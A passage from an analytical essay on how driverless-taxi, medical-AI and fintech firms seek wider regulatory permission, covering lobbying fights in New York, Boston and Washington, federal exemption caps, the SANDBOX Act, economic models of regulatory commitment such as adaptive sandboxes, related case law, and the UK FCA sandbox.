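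This gives companies a reason not to seek approval for a medical use that their customers have already found. Requiring approval for every chatbot that answers a health question would go too far, because it could cut people off from useful information, including people who cannot easily see a doctor. The Congressional Research Service describes proposals for a new framework that would treat generative AI more like a health care provider than a device, and the opposing view that the FDA's existing powers are enough. Those powers are most clearly sufficient when a company advertises its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, and much less certain to be sufficient when the company makes no medical claim but people use the chatbot for medical purposes anyway.

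## How firms seek political support for wider permission

A firm that cannot get wider permission under the existing rules can try to change them. Driverless taxi companies need to do this in New York, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C., where they can't carry passengers without a driver until politicians act. OpenAI has not needed to do this for health questions, because people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms anyway.

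### From a limited launch to a campaign

A limited launch gives people a reason to want more of the product. Passengers get used to it, local people get jobs, and investors put in money expecting growth. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, a price that makes little sense unless the company expands to many more cities. Some allies have other reasons, such as Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York, who supports driverless taxis because human drivers sometimes turn away blind passengers with service dogs.

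Where the company has no service yet, it has to find this support before it launches. Waymo leased a third site in Washington before it had permission to carry anyone there, and spoke of "hundreds of jobs" and tens of millions of dollars of investment, according to CleanTechnica (2026). It also wrote an article, *Navigating the Future* (2026), for a local newspaper and held a public conversation with the same paper. Collins (2026) covered the conversation in *Waymo, The Informer Conduct Conversation About Autonomous Vehicles*.

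The company then cites its safety record and asks an agency for a permit, a legislature for a statute, or Congress to override state and local rules. If one refuses, the company can try another. It can also point to places that allow more, as Waymo can with the ten or so cities where it already operates. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, has said it wants to expand to other states.

### What two theories predict

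In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) define the title term as running a business whose plan depends largely on getting the law changed. Their examples include Uber and Airbnb. Such firms lobby in the usual ways, but some also start in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and call on their users for help if regulators act. On this theory, a firm should do best where it can build a following before it needs permission.

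Critics have called this a threat to democratic deliberation. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) replies that they have overlooked its opportunities for democratic feedback. Legislators know more about a service after watching it run for a year than they could learn from forecasts alone, but by then they may also find it harder to refuse.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase. This happens because, as ProMarket (2021) explains, a few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each have a little at stake. Producers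 can then use the law to keep out competitors.

Stigler's claim is too sweeping, and later economists have qualified it. Conversable Economist (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's view that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, which can better afford to comply. California's test mileage requirement could favour them too. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours, while a newcomer with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days. New York's abandoned plan for driverless pilots included a $1 million fee, which would have been trivial for Waymo but not for a start-up.

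For driverless taxis, the two theories differ most on the newcomer's chances. Under Stigler's theory, the advantage lies with groups that are already organised, which in most cities means taxi owners, drivers' unions and Uber, whereas under Pollman and Barry's a popular newcomer has a good chance of beating them. New York and Washington are better tests of this than California because elected politicians there had to make a fresh decision. Waymo won in San Francisco and Los Angeles over the objections of city agencies and taxi workers, which seems to favour Pollman and Barry, but it didn't have to win a political contest because a state agency was applying criteria it had set in 2020.

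### New York, Boston and Washington

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots. She dropped the plan in February, citing resistance from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) lists the opponents as labour unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber backs. Two legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's failure in the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions.

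*Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports, based on state filings, that Waymo spent about $1.1 million lobbying New York officials from January to June 2026. Uber and a group it funds spent about $13.8 million, mostly on a change to car insurance law, and largely got what they wanted. The group's political committee also spent nearly $12 million supporting Hochul's primary campaign. Blair Horner, a New York watchdog, concluded that Uber had spent what it needed to win.

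Horner may be right about Uber, but the contrast with Waymo is weak evidence that money decided both outcomes, because the two companies wanted different laws and faced different opponents. The half-year totals also include more than four months after Hochul dropped the driverless plan, so Waymo spent some of its $1.1 million too late to save it.

Waymo has since changed its approach. In September 2026 a group called A Better Road Forward began campaigning for driverless cars in New York, with funding and advice from Waymo. Its advisory board includes a former speaker of the city council, a former head of the state's motor vehicle department and a leader of the Buffalo NAACP. Waymo says the board members speak for themselves. When the campaign began, Waymo's permit to test with a human driver in New York City had expired, and no company could run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

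Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a study of driverless taxis and a human safety operator in each one. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, supported the restrictions. A human operator in every car would remove most of the commercial reason to run the service. Waymo began testing in the city with people at the wheel, but said in early 2026 that it could not offer rides until Massachusetts legalised driverless cars.

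Washington came closer to approval. A law had required the city's transport department to report by autumn 2022 on how to accommodate driverless vehicles safely. The department still hadn't finished the report in February 2026, and council members were waiting for it. Council member Charles Allen also blamed the mayor for not issuing permits for driverless testing, while an official in the mayor's office told Axios, "It's not us". Masley explains in *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* that the department had never released the application for those permits. Waymo therefore could not carry out the driverless tests it would need before a commercial launch.

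Waymo responded by hiring lobbyists. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found from disclosure filings that the company was paying $10,000 a month each to a former council member's firm and to a lobbyist at the law firm Holland & Knight. Its roster also included another lobbying firm and eight current or former Waymo officials. The company also urged its supporters to write to the city government.

In July the council held a ten-hour hearing on a bill to allow the service. Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026) reports that the bill would have limited operators to 200 vehicles and charged them 15 cents a mile to fund public transport and help drivers who lost work. Rides could not have started before 2028. Waymo objected to the cap but apparently not to the fee. This makes commercial sense, because the fee would rise only as the business grew, while the cap would stop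 it from growing beyond 200 vehicles. If 200 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fee would come to $1.5 million.

Unions fought the bill to bring autonomous vehicles to Washington, DC. In October Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, wrote that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" because AI might displace jobs (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). A council committee killed the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). In Illinois, a pilot bill was stalled that month, and rideshare drivers were worried about their jobs (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

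These defeats fit both theories. Organised incumbents kept a newcomer out, as Stigler would expect, and the newcomer had no local passengers to call on for support, which Pollman and Barry would consider a serious handicap. The defeats fit less well with the common view that rich technology companies buy the rules they want.

### The federal cap on exempt vehicles

US safety standards were written for cars with drivers, so they require equipment such as a brake pedal. A manufacturer that wants to leave out such controls needs an exemption from NHTSA. Federal law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, and an exemption lasts up to two years. The cap doesn't restrict Waymo's current cars, which still have steering wheels and pedals.

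In July 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, won the first exemption for a commercial driverless car. It covers 5,000 vehicles, the most the cap allows over two years. According to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026), the exemption came with a promise that safety regulations would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". This promises wider permission without stating how far the technology must advance.

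Members of Congress have tried for years to raise the cap. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year and barred states from setting their own rules for the design and performance of driverless cars. The Senate's version stalled after objections from trial lawyers, safety groups and several Democratic senators. A 2026 House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would raise the cap to 90,000 from 2,500, the limit that still applied to Zoox's exemption.

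The old cap of 2,500 cars a year is already large enough to produce useful evidence. Suppose a manufacturer put 2,500 cars on the road at the start of each of two consecutive years, and each car drove 50,000 miles a year. The fleet would cover 375 million miles, 125 million in the first year and 250 million in the second. Showing that the cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers takes about 294 million miles without a death, so two years without one would be enough. The case for raising the cap before any manufacturer has reached it therefore has to be commercial. That case may be good, because a factory that can sell only 2,500 cars a year may never cover its costs, and then nobody would collect the evidence.

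NHTSA could also make the cap irrelevant without action by Congress. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. A car that meets the standards needs no exemption, so the cap limits fewer cars as NHTSA relaxes those standards.

Tesla has not waited for either change. According to Techdirt's Bode, it put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without seeking an exemption, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Tesla launched first and left the regulator to respond, which fits Pollman and Barry's account much more closely than Waymo's conduct does.

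The companies also lobby against each other. *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier. Uber spent about the same. Waymo wants a faster route to driverless service, while Uber wants a staggered rollout in which robotaxis work alongside human drivers. Yet *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!* (Denning, 2026) notes that the two are nominally partners, and Uber's app offers rides in Waymo's cars in Atlanta. A staggered rollout may be wise, but it would also protect Uber's existing business, so Uber's position is no less self-interested than Waymo's.

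### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let an AI firm ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal regulation that stands in the way of its product. The firm would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, but the science office could overrule a refusal on appeal. A waiver would last two years, and the firm could renew it for up to ten years in total.

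The bill also provides a way to make waivers permanent. The science office would report to Congress on how they had worked and recommend rules to repeal or amend. A temporary waiver for one firm's product could lead to a change in the law for everyone. This could be a sensible way to remove outdated rules if the report compared the results with a standard set beforehand. But the office would be judging waivers it had granted itself, and a firm that had served customers under a waiver for ten years would have strong reasons to lobby for a favourable report.

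Industry groups welcomed the bill, while the consumer group Public Citizen objected that it would treat Americans as test subjects. The Senate had not voted on it by early 2026. No one can say how much firms have spent lobbying on it, because federal disclosures list the bills a client lobbied on but give only one total for all its lobbying that quarter.

The bill would waive only federal rules. Cruz had also backed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

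### The cost of delay

Firms have a serious argument for moving quickly. If a product is safer than what it replaces, more people die when it is delayed. Kalra and Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report that compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled road deaths under many assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. In the model, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all cases over the first years. Over several decades it did so in every case, sometimes by more than half a million lives.

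The model produces this result partly because cars slightly safer than human drivers prevent some deaths as soon as they replace them. Early use also makes later cars safer, because the model assumes that developers learn from the cars' driving.

Carney (2026) makes a political version of the argument in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, accusing lawyers who profit from crashes of holding back safer cars. Some lawyers may have that motive, but it doesn't affect whether the cars are safer.

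The size of the loss depends on how many miles a delay affects. The Washington bill would have allowed 200 cars, which together might drive 10 million miles a year. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so cars that were 80% less deadly would save one life in about 12 years. The loss in injuries is greater. The 200 cars would prevent between 16 and 55 injury crashes a year if Washington's drivers have such crashes at a rate between those of Phoenix and San Francisco, and if Waymo's cars cut that rate by 82%, as they have elsewhere.

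This estimate assumes that every mile in a driverless taxi replaces a mile driven by a human. Some would replace train journeys, and some would be empty miles between passengers. If a third of the miles did not replace human driving, the number of crashes prevented would fall by about two fifths.

A more basic objection is that the benefit may not hold in a new city. RAND's model assumes cars that are safer on average, but a city council has to decide whether they will be safer on its own streets. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes already exceeds RAND's 75% threshold in the cities where it has driven most. The question in Washington or Boston is therefore how well that record carries over, for example to snow, rather than whether to wait for near-perfect cars.

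Waiting can also produce information. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the cars would prevent 5 serious injuries a year in a new city, and a 20% chance that some local hazard would make them cause 10 extra a year. Launching at once and never reconsidering would prevent an average of 10 injuries over five years (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 50). If the city waited a year, found out from supervised tests whether the cars were safe, and launched only if they were, it would prevent an average of 16 over the same five years (0.8 × 20).

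However, launching at once does better still if the city can learn the same thing in the first year and is willing to stop the service. It would then prevent 18 injuries on average (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 10). The choice depends on whether evidence would arrive during the wait and whether the city could in practice withdraw permission later. A firm that has grown too big to ban weakens its own case for launching at once, because people have less reason to believe the city would withdraw permission.

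Washington's delay was hard to defend on these grounds. The city's safety study was years late, and the city had not allowed the driverless tests that could have informed it. If the city learns nothing from waiting a year, it only loses a year of whatever benefit the cars would have brought.

### Telling influence from evidence

Waymo brings nearly the same crash record to every city, but some let it in and others refuse, so the record alone cannot explain their decisions. Cities differ in weather and streets, and different decisions can be reasonable if officials give reasons of that kind. New York's opponents had safety evidence to cite, including a federal investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child near a California school. But Hochul's stated reason for dropping the plan was opposition from stakeholders, and Waymo's published reduction in injury crashes was the same in March 2026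 as in December. Political opposition to the firm is therefore the likelier explanation.

Spending totals are a poor guide to influence. Mission Local (2026) reports that Waymo recorded much more lobbying activity in San Francisco in 2025 than in 2024 but spent less, $90,605 compared with $129,659, because it relied more on its own staff. A Teamsters council spent more than Waymo. Firms also tend to spend most where they expect the most resistance, so a simple comparison of cities could make lobbying look ineffective even if it helped in all of them.

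Changes to the text of a proposal are more revealing. If the Washington council had removed the 200-vehicle cap after meeting Waymo's lobbyists, with no new data on safety or congestion, the natural explanation would have been that the lobbyists influenced it. Evidence would better explain a decision to raise the cap after a year in which 200 cars caused few blockages. An outsider could tell these cases apart by comparing successive drafts with the record of meetings and the dates on which data arrived.

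It also helps to ask whether worse evidence would have changed the decision. California's utilities commission could have approved Waymo's extensions even if Waymo's cars had crashed twice as often, because commission staff were checking a passenger safety plan against a list of topics. The approvals could therefore have been largely insensitive to the crash record even without lobbying.

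## Why regulators struggle to bind their later decisions

Lobbying has the most effect when a regulator can decide each case as it arises. A regulator could protect itself by settling in advance what it will accept as proof, but when the time comes to decide, it often has reasons to do something else. This problem, called time inconsistency, can lead a regulator to widen an approval it had promised to keep narrow, or to refuse one it had all but promised.

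### Flood plains and patents

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can choose the best available action at every step and still do worse than if it had followed a fixed rule. In one of the paper's examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. If people believed that the government would never build the dams, they would stay away. But they can see that it will build them once people have moved in, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

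Their other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it. A government that acted on this would cancel patents as soon as inventors had done their work, and people would then have much less reason to invent.

In both cases people act on what they expect the government to do later. A government that decides afresh each time takes those past actions as given, so it ignores how people's expectations of its decision influenced them. Kydland and Prescott point out that this happens even if the government is far-sighted and everybody agrees on its goals.

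A regulator may say that it will refuse to let a driverless taxi service expand unless the firm meets certain criteria. But once the service has thousands of regular passengers, refusal would upset them and threaten jobs. A firm that expects the regulator to give in therefore has good reason to grow first and worry about the criteria later.

A firm that has just paid for a long trial is more like the inventor. The regulator already has the results, so it loses little by asking for another trial, even if the firm has met the agreed criterion. If it does, other firms will be less willing to pay for trials of their own.

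### A worked example

Suppose expanding a product's permission is worth +10 to the public if the product is safe and −40 if it is not, while leaving the permission unchanged is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the product is safe, expansion is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40. This is zero at *p* = 0.80, so the regulator should expand the permission only if it is at least 80% confident that the product is safe.

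Once the service is established, refusing to expand it might cause the regulator political trouble equivalent to a loss of 4. The regulator would then allow expansion whenever 50*p* − 40 is at least −4, that is, when *p* is at least 0.72. The public's payoffs have not changed, and the public loses 4 on average from an expansion at *p* = 0.72.

A lower bar is also easier for the firm to reach. Suppose everyone starts with a 50% belief that the product is safe, and the firm designs the test but must report the result honestly. The firm can't choose a test that raises the regulator's confidence on average, because a regulator that expected to become more confident should be more confident already. If a pass has probability *q* and raises the belief to the bar *b*, and a failure lowers it to *r*, then *qb* + (1 − *q*)*r* = 0.5. The chance of a pass is highest, at 0.5/*b*, when *r* is zero, meaning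 that a failure proves the product unsafe. For the regulator that faces no political penalty for refusing, the bar is 0.80 and the highest chance is 0.625. For the one that does face a penalty, the bar is 0.72 and the highest chance is about 0.694.

The firm gets these chances from a test that passes every safe product and some unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 500 are safe. With a bar of 0.80, the test can also pass 125 unsafe products, because 500/625 is 0.80. With a bar of 0.72, it can pass about 194 unsafe ones. The public then loses an average of 2.8 per application, whereas it breaks even at the higher bar.

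Breaking even is still a poor result, since a test that identified every unsafe product would be worth 5 per application. The regulator could get most of this by committing to a bar of 0.95. The firm would then need a better test, which only about 26 unsafe products would pass, and the public would gain about 3.9 per application. But if a firm brought evidence that put the probability at 0.85, expanding would be worth 2.5 to the public and refusing would be worth nothing, so the regulator would be tempted to break its promise even without political pressure.

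Pressure can greatly lower the regulator's threshold for expanding an approval. If the regulator loses 10 by refusing, the threshold is 0.60, and the firm can reach it with a probability of up to 0.833. If the regulator loses 15, the threshold is 0.50, which was everyone's starting belief, so the firm needs no evidence.

The opposite failure, in which firms doubt that the regulator will allow a promised expansion, can do just as much harm. Suppose a conclusive trial costs a firm $30 million, has an even chance of showing that the product is safe, and would earn the firm $100 million if the regulator then let it expand. The trial is worth running because its expected return of $50 million exceeds its cost. If the firm thinks there is only an even chance that the regulator will keep its word, the expected return falls to $25 million and the firm won't run the trial. The regulator then still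 sees only a 50% chance that the product is safe and cannot justify expansion, even though half of such products are safe.

### How much evidence a regulator should demand

Firms can seldom design a test however they like, but they may not need to. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that gathers evidence gradually, in public, and can apply for approval at any time. The firm stops as soon as the evidence reaches the bar. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, its chance of approval is again the starting belief divided by the bar. If research costs money, the firm gives up before the evidence becomes hopeless. For example, if the probability of safety starts at 0.50 and the firm quits when it falls to 0.20, the firm reaches a bar of 0.80 with probability (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.50.

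The regulator's temptation depends on its options when the firm applies. If it must give a final yes or no, it will accept anything above its break-even point of 0.80. If it can send the firm back for more evidence, it will require a higher value, because it benefits from research that the firm pays for. The higher threshold leads the firm to give up sooner when results are poor, so the regulator may end up with less evidence about products that looked doubtful early on.

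Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator able to commit should promise a standard between these two levels. Both sides do better than they would without commitment, because the firm faces an easier standard and the regulator gets more research. But the promise is hard to keep. The best standard rises with the regulator's initial confidence, so after encouraging early results, a regulator starting afresh would set a higher standard than it had promised. To the firm, the regulator would seem to be raising the standard because the product is doing well.

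Their model also gives a reason not to demand too much evidence. When research is expensive enough, society does better if the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application than if the regulator chooses a standard of evidence and commits to it. Social welfare here includes the firm's profits and research costs, which a regulator concerned only with users would ignore.

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, models a regulator that can change its approval standard while a firm tests a product. Under the best rule, the regulator keeps the standard fixed until the results are so poor that the firm is about to quit. It then lowers the standard just enough to keep the firm testing, and never raises it again. If the results keep getting worse, the regulator eventually rejects the product. Products that take a long time to win approval are therefore more likely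 to be bad.

Letting a firm repeat a failed trial can have this effect. Suppose a drug needs a score of +5 to pass its first trial but fails at −3. If the firm may run a second trial that again requires a gain of 5, it can win approval with a combined score of only +2. McClellan sees a similar logic in the FDA's 2018 decision to ease the standard for Alzheimer's drugs after a long run of failures had discouraged firms from trying.

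So a lower bar isn't always a sign that the regulator has given in. In the model, the regulator lowers the bar to get more evidence, and when both sides have the same information, it never sets the bar below its own break-even point. But a regulator that expands an approval at 0.72 because refusal is unpopular has gone below that point, and may have gained no further evidence.

McClellan finds that a fast track can help when firms know more than the regulator, as they often do. A firm that says it is confident faces a low bar at first, but if early results are poor, it loses the fast track and faces a higher bar than before. This discourages firms from exaggerating. The approach also requires the regulator to commit to its terms, because keeping its word to a less confident firm may oblige it to approve a product on evidence below its break-even point. McClellan argues that the FDA can make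 such promises credibly because it handles so many drugs that breaking one promise would damage its later dealings. A state office with a handful of AI pilots has a much smaller track record to protect.

### When the regulator can change its mind

The case for allowing a new activity early, such as driverless taxis in a new city, is stronger if the regulator can withdraw permission later. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) shows that this option can justify allowing even an activity that looks slightly harmful on average, as long as it is easy to undo. But the threat of reversal may stop a firm from starting something worthwhile. The regulator may then do better to promise not to reopen the decision, or to reopen it only if the harm is severe.

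Firms can also make it more expensive to reverse an approval. The US Federal Trade Commission allowed Facebook to buy WhatsApp in 2014 and sued the company six years later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that Facebook had meanwhile begun to integrate the two services, which would make separating them more expensive. In the worked example, a firm that does this raises the cost of refusal from 4 towards 15.

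The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that a pilot can build up a group of people who depend on it before anyone knows whether it works. Its case study is a US scheme that lets commercial users share radio frequencies with the military and other federal agencies. Such a group may form even if a firm makes no effort to create one.

Courts can also restrain firms, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has less reason to expand too soon. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) compare liability with approval beforehand and withdrawal afterwards. They favour liability when an activity brings small benefits to others, because it discourages excessive experimenting, but not when those benefits are large, because liability could then deter firms altogether.

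### The adaptive sandbox

The most ambitious answer to the commitment problem is a rule that the regulator would never want to break. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024, revised November 2025) propose one, an "adaptive sandbox", in *Robust Technology Regulation*. The firm may develop or deploy its technology freely up to a limit but not beyond it, and faces no taxes or subsidies that depend on how far it goes. The regulator moves the limit as it learns more.

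In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at first. The firm and the regulator both learn as the technology spreads, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because it keeps much of the profit while other people bear much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm has learned, or exactly how much risk it will accept, so it looks for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

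The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it were in charge and had only its own information. Suppose that is 500 cars for a driverless taxi service. If the firm stops at 300, it has probably seen something worrying, and the regulator, which is more cautious than the firm, would have wanted to stop too if it had seen the same thing. If the firm reaches 500, the public gets what it would have got with the regulator in charge. Either way, the regulator does at least as well as it would have by running the service itself.

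The limit has to be firm because the regulator can't tell how confident the company is. A company that is 95% sure its cars are safe will ask to run more of them, but so will one that is 75% sure, if 75% is enough for its own purposes. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second company's view weak optimism. It arises when disasters are rare, because each month without one makes the company a little more confident, though not confident enough to satisfy a more cautious regulator with the same information.

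Without a strict limit, small differences in attitudes to risk can matter a great deal. In one example, the regulator's aversion to risk is 2 on a standard scale. The public's worst-case result levels off as the technology grows if the firm's aversion is 1.6, but gets worse without end if it is 1.4. An ordinary tax on growth does not solve this, because a tax that is right for what people believe today may be too low to stop a firm that later becomes weakly optimistic.

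Subsidies are worse because they encourage a firm to keep going after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen's complaint that financial regulators became cheerleaders for the firms in their sandboxes. If official support works like a subsidy, a firm in a sandbox may ignore warnings that would otherwise make it stop.

### Why the sandbox needs no promise

A regulator running an adaptive sandbox has no clear reason to abandon it at any stage. If the firm stops at 300 cars, the regulator infers that stopping was right and doesn't offer better terms to get it moving again. If the firm is still growing towards the limit of 500, the regulator hasn't learned enough to identify a rule that would be better whatever the firm knows. If the firm reaches 500, the firm may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator still has a reason to hold the limit. Other rules can give the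 same worst-case guarantee, such as one that rewards a firm for reaching the limit. But partway through, the regulator would want to cancel the reward, because it discourages the firm from stopping after bad news.

This is an advantage over a fixed criterion, but Koh and Sanguanmoo describe their test of time consistency as "quite weak". The regulator counts as tempted to change its rule only if another rule would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some. A regulator that trusted its best guess about the firm, and cared less about the worst case, might still want to raise the limit early.

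The sandbox also avoids the commitment problem partly because the regulator promises less. The limit is always the point where the regulator would stop given what it currently knows, so the firm can't be sure that a particular result will let it expand. This uncertainty does no harm in the model, where the regulator gets evidence automatically as the technology spreads. It would matter for a drug trial, or for a prescribing pilot in which physicians must review hundreds of cases, because the firm has to decide whether the evidence is worth paying for.

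In the model, nobody can undo deployment. This fits an AI model whose files anyone can download, but a city can take driverless taxis off the road. If withdrawal is easy, a strict limit may be too cautious. In practice withdrawal is often legal but unpopular, which makes the assumption more realistic. But if unpopularity deters the regulator, that undermines the model's other main assumption, that the regulator cares only about the public's gains and losses.

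An adaptive limit follows the regulator's judgement, so it can't protect the public when political pressure has distorted that judgement. Suppose the regulator in the worked example, which faces a political penalty of 4 for refusing, sets the limit. It would raise the limit at a 72% probability of safety and see no reason to change its mind later. The rule would be consistent over time but too lax. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave political feasibility to further research.

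In Koh and Sanguanmoo's original model, people learn about a technology only as it spreads. But some harms, such as those of an outdated prescription, take time to appear however many people use a product. Their newer paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), therefore caps how much a technology may grow in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They again find that, under similar assumptions, the regulator doesn't need to bind itself to the rule. A speed limit suits driverless taxis better than a single cap on the fleet, since it would stop a firm from going from 100 cars to 1,000 before anyone had studied the first few hundred.

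### Legal limits on commitment

A regulator that wants to bind itself can legally do so only in part. A US federal agency must follow its own binding regulations while they are in force, but it can change them. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, but doesn't have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. The agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

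This requirement can still stop a careless reversal. In 1981, NHTSA cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. The Court sent the matter back to the agency to reconsider, but did not forbid it to change the rule. State agencies have their own rules, and California law lets the CPUC alter or cancel its past decisions after giving notice and an opportunity to be heard.

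When a regulator makes a promise by contract, the government may have to pay damages for breaking it. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. The banks could seek damages but could not get the old accounting rules back. A firm in one of Utah's AI pilots would have a weaker claim, because the state can end its agreement at will.

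English law has a rule against fettering discretion, which means that an official given a choice by Parliament must not decide every case in advance. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy so long as the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A regulator may therefore publish an expansion criterion and normally follow it, as bank supervisors and aviation authorities do. But it could lose in court if it refused to consider a firm's argument that its case was different.

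English courts will sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise. In the *Coughlan* case of 1999, a health authority had told a small group of severely disabled patients that they could stay in their home for life. The Court of Appeal would not let the authority close the home, because it did not have a strong enough public reason for breaking its promise. A regulator with fresh evidence that a product was dangerous would usually have such a reason, so it could still refuse to widen an approval even if the firm had met every criterion.

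Legislation is the firmest commitment available to a regulator, because the regulator cannot change it alone. That is why the FDA can't simply ignore a change control plan it has authorised, and why Utah's office can't extend a pilot beyond three years. But legislators can change the law. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which drew on a panel of experts in European AI policy, concludes that lasting rules depend less on clever drafting than on continued political support. It cites the EU's move towards deregulation as a current test. The Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's duties for medical devices, barely a year after the Act became law, suggests that firms can't rely even on dates set in statute.

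### Limits that developers set themselves

A developer that restricts its own product can lift the restriction at any time. Because its model Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking, the AI company Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain gain in its ability to find them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Governments appear to have had no formal veto over either decision. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to get approval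 before a release. The European Commission did not gain the power to restrict a model's access to the market until August. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the Preview, but it does not license models. Officials may have had some influence in private, but formally it was Anthropic, which stood to gain from the release, that decided the safeguards were good enough.

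## How financial sandboxes and restricted bank licences let firms grow

Anthropic could decide for itself when to release Claude Fable 5, but most financial firms need a licence before they can serve anyone. The regulator also decides when to lift the licence's limits, such as a cap on a new bank's deposits. Regulators have let firms start small mainly through sandboxes, in which the firm and the regulator negotiate the limits for each test, and restricted bank licences, whose limits the regulator publishes in advance.

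### The British sandbox from application to exit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, opened its sandbox to applications in 2016. A firm must show that its product is new, would benefit consumers and needs a live test. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* explains that staff screen applications within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials usually takes another 8 to 12 weeks to review those that pass. A successful firm then has about four weeks to prepare its test with a case officer. If the test involves a regulated activity, the firm also needs a restricted authorisation, which lets it do only what it has agreed with the FCA.

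Most tests last about six months. The firm then has three months to send in a final report. If the test went well, it can apply to have the restrictions removed and become fully authorised.

The FCA sets no standard cap on the number of customers. In its application guide, it asks the firm how many customers the test needs for a meaningful result without exposing too many people to risk. The firm also proposes its own measures of success, its safeguards, and a plan for winding down if the test has to stop early. The FCA accepts the firm only once both have agreed the plan.

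Negotiating each test separately makes sense because an app for pocket money and a platform for trading bonds need different limits. But the guide suggests judging success by measures such as cost, time and customer behaviour, and doesn't require a measure of harm. The FCA also keeps proposals confidential, so outsiders can't check a firm's results against the standard it agreed to meet.

A short test with few customers can miss harms that are slow to appear or rare. A six-month test of three-year loans covers at most a sixth of each loan's term, and many borrowers get into trouble later. If none of 500 customers in a test suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate at 0.6%. That would still allow up to 3,000 cases among 500,000 customers after a full launch.

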